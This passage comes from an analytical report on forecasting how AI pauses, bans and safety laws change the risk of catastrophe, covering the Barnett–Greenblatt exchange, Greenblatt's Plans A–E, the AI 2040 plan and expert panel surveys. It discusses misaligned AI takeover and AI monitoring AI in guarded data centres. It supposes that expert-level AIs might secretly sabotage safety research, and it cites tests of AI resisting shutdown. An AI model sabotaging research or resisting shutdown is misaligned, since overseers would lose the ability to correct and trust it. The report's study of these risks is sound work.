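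Opinion is most divided on an indefinite pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a halt until superintelligence can be developed safely is the only acceptable way to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a stable, long-term moratorium may be the only way to gain enough time. By contrast, Matthew Barnett wrote in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another post for the 2023 debate, that such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

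Barnett put the chance that society would end up with an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined this as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Such restrictions can begin as temporary ones. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but became part of a permanent phase-out.

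Barnett's main concern was enforcement. In 2023, about $1 million bought 10²⁴ operations, which he thought might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. Even if a global ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, the normal fall in prices could undo the increase within about a decade. Governments would then have to police algorithms and ordinary computers, and he thought sustaining the pause for more than a few decades might take a global police state.

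A long pause also prolongs other dangers that safe AI might reduce. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he put the chance that the next 100 years without AI would end in ruin or severe decline at more than 50%. He still favoured short, carefully designed pauses. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a pause reduces the total risk only if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks a pause could easily do that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

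The same pause can lower or raise the risk depending on which outcomes count as a catastrophe. If one country used military supremacy to enforce a global halt, the chance of extinction might fall while the chance of a lasting dictatorship rose. This concentration of power is Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint. A survey that counts only deaths would leave out the risk of dictatorship, but Saeri and colleagues counted a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe in their Delphi study.

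### The exchange between Barnett and Greenblatt

Barnett returned to the subject in 2025 in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Both gave numbers.

| | Barnett | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years | 4% | 6% |
| Misaligned AI takes over | no figure | 30%, if transformative AI arrives |
| Pause under discussion | one year | two years, only under certain conditions |
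| Effect | no meaningful reduction | cuts the risk of takeover by about a half, or maybe a third |

Greenblatt built his 6% from three estimates. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within the 30 years at 85%, the chance of a takeover if it did at 30%, and the chance of extinction if AI took over at 25%. Multiplying them gives 6.4%. The first two imply a 25.5% chance of a takeover, so a pause that cut this risk by a third to a half would lower it by about 8.5 to 13 percentage points. If the pause reduced the risk of extinction in the same proportion, that risk would fall by only 2 or 3 points.

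Barnett's 4% is the chance of extinction, while Greenblatt's 30% is the chance of a takeover that some or all people might survive. Comparing these figures therefore exaggerates how far apart the two men are. Their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by 2 percentage points, and most of their disagreement is about what a pause would achieve.

Barnett doubted that researchers would do much productive safety work during a pause. In his view, they learn from developing AI and using it in the real world, and a pause would interrupt that. He also feared that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world less free and dynamic.

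The pause Greenblatt had in mind would begin when AI systems could automate all safety-related work. It would stop only the growth of general capability, so companies could keep finding new uses for existing systems. He thought AI might otherwise go from the level of a human researcher to vastly superhuman in less than a year, possibly in less than four months. He wanted to stretch this transition to at least two and a half years. No slowdown would be necessary if the transition was going to take much longer than that anyway, or if developers had already found a robust way to control their systems.

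On his account, rapid progress would itself break the feedback loop that Barnett valued, because developers would have no time to learn from one generation of AI before building the next. A pause might give them two years instead of a few months, and they might devote 70% of their effort to safety instead of about 7%.

Someone who agreed with Barnett about the speed of progress could accept Greenblatt's policy and expect it never to take effect. A survey that asked only about "a pause" would record the two as opponents without revealing this. (Greenblatt has also published estimates for five broader plans, which differ in much more than the length of a pause.)

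Greenblatt also worked out how small a benefit would justify a delay. Counting only people alive today, he judged a takeover about as bad as the death of three-fifths of humanity, and a year's delay in the benefits of AI about as bad as the death of 0.5%. A year's pause would then be worth it if it cut the risk of takeover by about a fortieth. He estimated that a two-year pause would cut the risk by more than ten times that much, so he would still favour the pause if the true reduction were much smaller, but not if a pause raised the risk.

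### Asking about direction, and reporting it

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that the risk without a pause is 20%. Half expect a pause to lower it to 16%, and half expect a pause to raise it to 24%. The mean change is zero, although nobody on the panel expects no change. The median change is also zero, because it lies halfway between −4 and +4 percentage points. If one more forecaster with either view joined the panel, the median would move to that forecaster's figure.

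The table compares this panel with two others.

| Panel | Expected shifts, in percentage points | Mean | Share expecting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50 people say −4, 50 say +4 | 0 | 50% |
| Indifferent | 100 people say 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lopsided | 90 people say −0.1, 10 say +5 | +0.41 | 10% |

A government should respond differently to the first two panels. If the indifferent panel is right, further study of the pause would not help reduce the risk of catastrophe. But if each half of the divided panel is equally likely to be right, finding out which half is right would lower the risk by 2 points on average. Half the time the government would impose the pause and lower the risk by 4 points, and the other half it would leave the risk as it was.

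A report should therefore give the share of people expecting harm beside every average. That share isn't enough on its own. In the lopsided panel, nine people in ten expect a benefit, but the mean is a rise in risk because the minority expects a much larger effect. A report should also give the typical size of the shift, separately for those who expect risk to fall and those who expect it to rise.

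Like a panel's average, one forecaster's estimate can combine cases where a pause lowers the risk with cases where it raises it. A forecaster might think that the risk is 20% without a pause, 12% if her country pauses and its rival follows, and 23% if the rival races on. If she gives each response an even chance, her risk shift is −2.5 points. Another forecaster might expect a shift of −2.5 points whatever the rival does. Both would report the same number, but only the first would change her mind about the sign if she learned that the rival would race on.

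To capture this, researchers could ask each person for a distribution over effects: the probability that the pause lowers the risk by more than half a point, changes it by less than that, or raises it by more than half a point. They could also ask how large the effect would be in each case and what fact would determine which case is right. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends stating uncertainty as explicit probability distributions. It cites a decades-long dispute in California among oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and others. After a model focused the discussion on particular assumptions and objectives, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on the same plan.

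Survey questions need to let respondents say that a pause would raise the risk. If asked "How much would a pause reduce the risk?", a sceptic may write zero even though she thinks a pause would increase it. The nuclear study by Williams, Karger and colleagues used neutral wording, which allowed about a tenth of participants to say that one policy would backfire. Surveys should also offer "no effect" and "don't know" as separate answers, because "no effect" is a definite view.

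It is useful for surveys to record the reasons behind people's answers, because people can change their minds. For example, the researcher who wrote *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* began a conversation with another researcher as an advocate of a pause and ended it more wary. If a survey records which fact each person's answer depends on, researchers can tell later whether new evidence should have changed that answer.

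When a panel splits into camps, each camp's results should be reported separately. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues kept the estimates of the worried and sceptical groups apart, and an average would have described neither group. The AI Futures Project also kept its staff's views separate, though in words rather than numbers, when it discussed whether to start slowing AI aggressively straight away. Some staff thought this would clearly be good in expectation, while others thought it would be neutral or weakly good.

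In the divided panel above, half expect the pause to lower the risk by 4 points and half expect it to raise the risk by 4 points. An honest summary would give both estimates and note that nobody expects the pause to have no effect.

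## Why do beliefs about alignment difficulty decide how much policy seems to matter?

*Alignment difficulty* is the time and effort it would take before people could safely rely on AI systems much more capable than themselves. Two forecasters can agree on how long a pause would last, who would obey it and what rivals would do, yet give very different estimates of its effect if one thinks researchers need only a few more months to solve this problem and the other thinks they need decades.

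Nobody knows how much that is. Kokotajlo calls it a "big unknown" in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview in which he said a pause of a few months would probably be too short. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish in a few years.

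He expects developers to make stops along the way, and a safe design may also be less efficient. If it needed ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, a developer would have to wait for more chips or accept slower progress.

Many AI researchers think the problem is much smaller. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 35% of surveyed experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Someone who believes this has little reason to want extra time for safety research, because they expect developers to be able to turn off a dangerous system after building it.

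### Effort needed and effort available

A simple model shows how these beliefs affect the value of a policy. Let *N* be the amount of safety work needed, *W* the amount researchers will do without the policy, and *x* the amount the policy adds. A catastrophe follows if the work done falls short of the work needed. Its probability is P(N > W) without the policy and P(N > W + x) with it, so

**risk shift = −P(W < N ≤ W + x)**

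The policy prevents a catastrophe only in futures where the existing work would be too little and the extra work would be enough. A forecaster who thinks those futures are unlikely will expect the policy to reduce the risk only slightly, however worried she is about AI.

Suppose researchers will have one year for serious safety work before AI becomes dangerous, and a law would give them two more. The table shows three forecasters with different beliefs about alignment. The numbers are invented.

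| Alignment is | One year is enough | One to three years needed | More than three years needed | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Middling | 30% | 55% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Nearly impossible | 1% | 3% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

The law lowers the risk by 55 percentage points for the forecaster in the middle, more than three-quarters of her initial risk. It lowers the risk by only 2 points for the optimist, who thinks researchers would almost certainly have succeeded anyway, and by only 3 for the pessimist, who thinks they will almost certainly fail even with the extra time.

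In relative terms, the law cuts the optimist's estimate of the risk by two-thirds and the pessimist's by only 3%. If a survey reported only relative reductions, the optimist would look almost as enthusiastic about the law as the forecaster in the middle.

Two people can give the same overall estimate of the risk but disagree about how much the law would help. A fourth forecaster might give a 30% chance that one year is enough, a 2% chance that researchers need one to three years, and a 68% chance that they need longer. Like the forecaster in the middle, she puts the risk without the law at 70%, but she expects the law to lower it by only 2 points. She thinks alignment is either nearly solved or far from solved, so two more years would be unlikely to make the difference.

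Extra time also doesn't always produce much more safety work. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one that began with a deal between the United States and China, the players kept reducing the computing power available for AI development without finding out how developers used what remained. Few researchers could work with advanced models, and the models couldn't do safety research, so alignment made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

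The exercises that began with such a deal went much better on average than the others. But the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned, so the results partly reflect the players' beliefs about alignment difficulty. The exercises are more useful for finding ways a policy could fail than for estimating how often it would.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, governments would let developers build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, then pause there and set those systems to work on alignment. This could add tens of billions of researcher-years of work, far more than the plan's length in calendar years. The systems would work in heavily guarded data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them, because nobody could be sure at first that the systems were trustworthy.

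Whether this research counts as useful effort depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy to get honest work out of expert-level AIs, a pause of a few years could be worth centuries of human research. If those AIs secretly sabotage the research, even a billion of them may add nothing. Two people who agree on the length of the pause and the number of AI researchers could therefore still disagree enormously about *x*.

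### Why a ban is different

A ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on researchers solving alignment, as long as the ban holds. Suppose it has a 60% chance of holding throughout the forecast period, and the risk returns to its original level if it fails. The next table compares this ban with the law that adds two years of research.

| Alignment is | Risk with neither | Risk with two more years | Risk with the ban |
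|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Middling | 70% | 15% | 28% |
| Nearly impossible | 99% | 96% | 40% |

The ban removes 60% of the risk in every row, so the reduction in percentage points grows as alignment gets harder. It is about 2 points for the optimist, 42 for the forecaster in the middle and 59 for the pessimist. The forecaster in the middle would prefer two more years of research, while the pessimist would much prefer the ban. It is therefore consistent to think that moderate regulation is nearly useless and that a ban is essential.

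The comparison depends heavily on the 60%. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If alignment is nearly impossible, a ban might have to last longer than any of these agreements.

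Secret projects also limit how long a ban can work. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design ever more capable successors.

Kokotajlo prefers the *AI 2040* plan to a complete shutdown partly because he expects a shutdown to break down eventually, after which companies would race again at full speed. He says he might switch sides if a shutdown proved more feasible and more stable. His disagreement with people who want a shutdown is therefore partly about politics. Someone who shared his view of alignment but thought a shutdown would last 50 years could reasonably prefer the shutdown.

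A temporary ban can also give safety researchers more time. If they keep working while it is in force, the risk after it ends may be lower than if there had been no ban. The forecaster in the middle would expect the largest benefit from this, because she thinks a few years' work could be enough. The pessimist would still expect most of the ban's benefit to come from the years in which nobody builds the dangerous system.

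### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how the risk of an AI takeover varies with the effort governments and companies put into preventing one. It describes four plans and a fifth case with almost no plan. The five cases differ mainly in *political will*, meaning how much sacrifice and delay people in power will accept for safety.

| Plan | Who acts | Time and effort for safety |
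|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About ten years of heavy investment and slow, controlled progress |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years, used for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives safety little support | A limited share of the company's computing power |
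| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

The estimated risk of takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. In Plans C and D, the people in charge of safety aim for a *handoff*, in which they entrust further safety work to AI systems they have had little time to check. Under Plan C, the handoff could be hasty and "janky".

The two figures suggest a view of alignment close to the middle row of the earlier tables. If the plans differed only in how much safety work they produced, Greenblatt's estimates would imply a 25% chance that almost no dedicated work is needed, a 7% chance that even ten years' work is too little, and a 68% chance that the amount needed is in between. Someone with this view should expect large benefits from policies that add safety work. A forecaster who thought alignment was nearly impossible would estimate a high risk under all five plans, and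 one who thought it was easy would estimate a low risk under all of them.

However, the 68-point difference between Plans A and E isn't the effect of any single law. A government willing to negotiate a ten-year slowdown would probably also require tests, pay for safety research and punish reckless companies. Its officials would be more likely to enforce the rules, and company leaders might be more cautious even without the rules.

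A legislature also can't simply choose Plan A. It can pass a law that makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and that may lower the risk within each. The overall risk is the sum, across all the plans, of each plan's probability multiplied by its risk:

**overall risk = P(A) × risk under A + P(B) × risk under B + … + P(E) × risk under E**

Suppose a law shifted 2 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A. With Greenblatt's figures, the overall risk would fall by 2% of the 68-point difference in risk between the two plans, or about 1.4 points. The reduction may be smaller, because a world that the law only just pushed into Plan A might have less committed leaders than a typical Plan A world, and so a risk above 7%.

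Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving the chances of Plans C and D, even though Plan A is much safer. This makes sense if Plan A is unlikely and a few well-placed employees could get a company to do more than it otherwise would.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with five others, according to the *ai 2040 plan a thread*, an online discussion of the proposal. Its lettered plans don't exactly match Greenblatt's own. In *AI 2040*, Plan B includes efforts to hold back Chinese AI, possibly through sabotage. Plan D is an unrestrained race, so it overlaps heavily with Greenblatt's Plans D and E. *AI 2040* also includes a Plan S, which shuts down AI development altogether.

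The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its announcement gives no estimate of the risk. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. This is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but Kokotajlo may have been counting disasters other than an AI takeover, such as a world war. They were also describing different versions of Plan A, nine months apart, so the figures don't show that they disagree about alignment.

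Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5% to 20%. If every other future had the 75% risk of Greenblatt's Plan E, raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 20% would lower the overall risk by about 10 points. The actual reduction would be smaller, because many of the other futures would include some safety effort.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* outlines the technical work that a company should do under Plan C. It assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk. Even so, it says that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. The original roadmap, which is a rough draft, predicts that companies will do something "much less reasonable" in practice. On this view, a law that merely allowed a careful company to use up its lead on safety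 work would still leave a very large risk.

### What worried experts and sceptics disagreed about

Alignment difficulty is only one reason why estimates of AI risk differ. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for others in an eight-week debate it organised in April and May 2023 between 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

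The two groups changed their minds very little. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

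The researchers identified four important disagreements:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The second is closest to alignment difficulty, or *N* in the model. The fourth is about how much safety work people will do, or *W*. But the first and third are about whether dangerous AI will arrive before 2100 and whether a failure of alignment would really kill nearly everyone. A fuller model would include them:

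**risk = P(very capable AI arrives) × P(the work falls short) × P(the shortfall causes a catastrophe)**

For example, a sceptic might agree with the middling forecaster that the work has a 70% chance of falling short. If she also thinks that very capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2100, and that a shortfall would have a 2% chance of destroying humanity, she would estimate the risk at 0.14%. A law that cuts the chance of a shortfall from 70% to 15% would lower her estimate to 0.03%. She would expect the law to reduce the risk by the same proportion as the middling forecaster did, but by only 0.11 percentage points.

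The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40%. Many sceptics therefore weren't confident that people would learn to control AI. They mainly doubted that AI would wipe out humanity within the century.

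Few of the disagreements are likely to go away soon. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing them was what safety testers would conclude by 2030 about AI's ability to act independently and resist being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A change in policy, however, did seem to affect some estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In terms of the model, they had raised their estimate of how much people would do about the problem, not lowered their estimate of how hard it was. But three people's explanations can't show how much a particular law would matter.

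### Two ways of looking at AI

Field asked more directly what experts believe about controlling AI. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that developers could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophes.

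These beliefs correlated with preferences about the pace of development. Respondents who wanted companies to build AI better at science than the best human scientists "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs. Those who never wanted anyone to build it gave the statement an average of 1.8. Field comes closest here to connecting alignment difficulty with policy, but he measured when people wanted the technology, not how much a delay would lower the risk.

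Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. Only 21% of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew another safety term, "scalable oversight", 15% thought they could always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

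The evidence for this explanation is weak. People may learn the terms because they are already worried, and the safety researchers in the sample both knew the terms and were more worried than everyone else. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also had respondents read one of four short articles, chosen at random, and none of the articles clearly changed their views. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to test it.

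### What safety leaders want more of

A more recent survey, from February 2026, asked 59 people who work on these risks to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. All were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so even people who consider the danger serious enough to work on disagree greatly about how large it is.

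They also rated whether each area should get more or fewer resources, from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). Work against people using AI to seize power had the highest mean rating, at 0.78, while work against takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 tended to favour more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected this later tended to favour less.

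Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

Respondents may prefer policy to technical research because they think alignment is of middling difficulty, so that buying time would help. Or they may think alignment is nearly impossible and want a ban. Some said they had favoured neglected areas, so they may instead believe that technical research already has enough money. The survey measured how worried respondents were and what they wanted funded, but not how much they expected any policy to lower the risk.

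The results are a poor guide to what AI experts in general think. People who attend a meeting about existential risk usually take it seriously already, and one critic argued that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Some respondents also noted that losing control to AI would not necessarily be a disaster if the AI preserved human values, so respondents may have been estimating different outcomes.

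### The missing study

None of these studies compared people's beliefs about how hard alignment is with their estimates of how much particular policies would change the risk. Field asked about beliefs but not about the effects of policies. Greenblatt estimated the risk at different levels of effort, but his estimates are one person's. The nuclear study shows that researchers can get estimates for several policies from one group, and they could easily add questions about alignment difficulty to an AI version.

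Respondents could divide 100 points among several estimates of how much work alignment might need, such as less than one year, one to three years, three to ten years, and more than ten. The researchers would have to specify how many people and AI systems were doing the work, or one respondent might picture a small team and another a billion AIs. Each respondent would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe with no new policy, with a law that adds two years of research, and with a ban on superintelligence.

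If the researchers calculated only a correlation, they could wrongly conclude that beliefs about alignment don't affect how much people expect from extra research time, when those beliefs explain nearly all of it. In the invented example, the two-year law lowers the risk by 2 points for the optimist, 55 for the forecaster in the middle and 3 for the pessimist. If the three beliefs are numbered 1, 2 and 3 in order of difficulty, their correlation with the law's effect is only about 0.02. For the ban, the correlation is about 0.97.

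Comparing answers about the two policies would also help distinguish beliefs about alignment from general support for regulation. A respondent who simply approved of AI laws would expect both policies to work well, while one who thought alignment was nearly impossible should expect very little from two more years of research and a great deal from a ban that held.

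## Through which channels is a policy supposed to act, and can they be estimated separately?

Beliefs about alignment matter most for policies that work by giving researchers more time. A policy can also work by slowing AI development, easing a race between companies or keeping dangerous models away from criminals. Each of these ways a measure can affect the risk is called a *channel*. To judge licensing as a whole, a forecaster must guess how it would affect every channel and how much each change would alter the risk. Few people can do this in their heads, so some researchers split the question into parts and combine the answers with arithmetic.

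Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to estimate the channels separately. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they note that a forecast of AI's effect on the economy combines beliefs about how capable AI will become with beliefs about what capable AI would do. They asked economists and others about each, and found that disagreement about the long run came mainly from beliefs about what capable AI would do. If the same is true of catastrophes, two experts could agree on how much a law would slow AI and still disagree about whether slowing it would reduce the risk.

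### The formula for one channel

To estimate the speed channel, researchers describe a few scenarios for how fast AI advances. They ask how likely each one is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it. The overall risk is then a weighted sum, like the one for Greenblatt's five plans:

**risk = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe in that scenario)**

The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping.

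The same approach works for other channels if researchers can describe the steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyberattacks and sudden and gradual loss of control, to find where an intervention could interrupt the sequence.

### Wave 9 of the expert panel

The best figures for the speed channel come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. When the panel began in 2025, it also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. The institute's *Experts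 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and Wave 8, which ended in May 2026.

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues describe scenarios with the same names in more detail. In their slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. A moderate scenario lies between the two.

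The table shows the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity.

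The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%, so the 2% AI risk implies a total of about 7%. The risk from other causes is therefore about 5% in either scenario. This rough calculation suggests that these experts don't expect fast AI progress to reduce the risk from pandemics or nuclear war much, which weakens the argument that slowing AI is dangerous because it prolongs other risks.

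### A policy that slows progress

Suppose a policy cuts the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 10%, and slow progress is the only alternative. With the panel's figures for 2100, the risk without the policy is

**0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%**

and the risk with it is

**0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%**

The risk would fall by 1.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of 36%. By 2050 the risk would fall from 2.2% to 1.4%, also a 36% reduction.

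The same method can estimate the harm a slowdown would do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the next wave, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. A policy that shifted 20 percentage points of probability from rapid to slow progress would mean 230,000 more expected deaths from the three diseases in 2050 and two years less life expectancy in 2100.

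Lowering the probability of a catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 1.6 percentage points would save about 13 million lives on average. The extra deaths from the three diseases would have to continue at the 2050 rate for more than 50 years to cancel that out. The comparison leaves out other medical advances, which could easily be worth more than progress against these three diseases.

### Slow by law and slow by luck

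All these calculations assume that slow progress is equally safe whatever causes it. But a law, unlike a technical obstacle, can expire, and it may not bind rivals abroad.

In the example, the law slows progress in 20% of possible futures. Without the law, all of these futures would have had rapid progress and a 10% risk. The next table shows how the result depends on their risk when the law slows progress.

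| Risk by 2100 in the futures the law slows | Overall risk with the law | Risk shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | −1.8 points |
| 2% | 2.8% | −1.6 points |
| 6% | 3.6% | −0.8 points |
| 10% | 4.4% | 0 |
| 15% | 5.4% | +1.0 points |

The panel's 2% is right only if a slowdown imposed by law is exactly as safe as the average future in which AI progresses slowly. A legal slowdown could be safer, since a government willing to slow AI down would probably also insist on safety research. It could also be more dangerous than rapid progress if a less careful rival took the lead.

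The scenarios can also miss a law's effects. Karger and colleagues told their forecasters that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation might delay its use. A law that keeps a dangerous model off the market can therefore make the world much safer without changing the scenario. An estimate based only on the chance of rapid progress would leave out this benefit.

### Medians are not one person's beliefs

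The panel's medians of 2% and 10% may come from different people. Consider three invented experts. The first puts the risk at 2% with slow progress and 3% with rapid progress, the second at 1% and 10%, and the third at 10% and 11%. The medians are again 2% and 10%, but two of the three experts think rapid progress adds only 1 point. By their figures, the policy in the example would lower the risk by 0.2 points instead of 1.6.

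The institute can avoid this by calculating the difference for each respondent and then taking the median, as it did for AI's share of the total risk.

The panel's overall forecasts provide another check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no assumption about the speed of AI progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If progress could only be slow or rapid, these forecasts would imply that the chance of rapid progress was 24%, 25% and 38% respectively. But all three figures should be the same, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 whichever date the catastrophe forecast covers.

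The moderate scenario could explain the mismatch. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the average expert gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the overall forecast of 5% by 2100 implies a risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress, between the 2% under slow progress and the 10% under rapid progress. A law that turned rapid progress into moderate progress in a fifth of futures would lower the overall risk by 1.1 percentage points.

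Even the weights are uncertain, because respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone who is sure that 23% will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that they all will.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from leading AI models, the best of which matched superforecasters on the institute's accuracy benchmark in July 2026. In September, four models each forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 on the assumption that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of what that model expected. Their estimates of the risk rose by a factor of 1.42. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents such forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policy affect the risk. Like the panel's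 forecasts, they are conditional, so they may not show the effect of a law that changed the speed of progress.

### Why the channels don't add up

Suppose another law doesn't change the speed of progress but makes companies do enough safety work to halve the risk under rapid progress, from 10% to 5%. The table compares this law with the one that slows AI down.

| Laws in force | Risk by 2100 | Fall |
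|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.4% | |
| Slower progress | 2.8% | 1.6 points |
| More safety work | 2.9% | 1.5 points |
| Both | 2.3% | 2.1 points |

Adding the separate effects would give a fall of 3.1 points, which is one point too large, because the safety law helps only when progress is rapid and the other law makes rapid progress less common.

Channels can also affect one another directly. In Wave 9, the median expert predicted that Americans would report cybercrime losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The speed of progress therefore affects misuse, and adding separate survey estimates for the two would count some of the same harm twice.

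The effect of an AI race is even harder to estimate separately because it comes mostly from making other failures more likely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked AI models for the primary cause of an existential catastrophe. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers, an AI race 10%, and malicious use almost none. Ending the race could still remove more than a tenth of the risk, because developers might then have time to prevent a loss of control.

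### What has an estimate

Each channel involves two effects, the measure's effect on the channel and the channel's effect on the risk. The table shows how each kind of measure might affect the four channels. The directions shown come from arguments for and against the measures, not from survey results.

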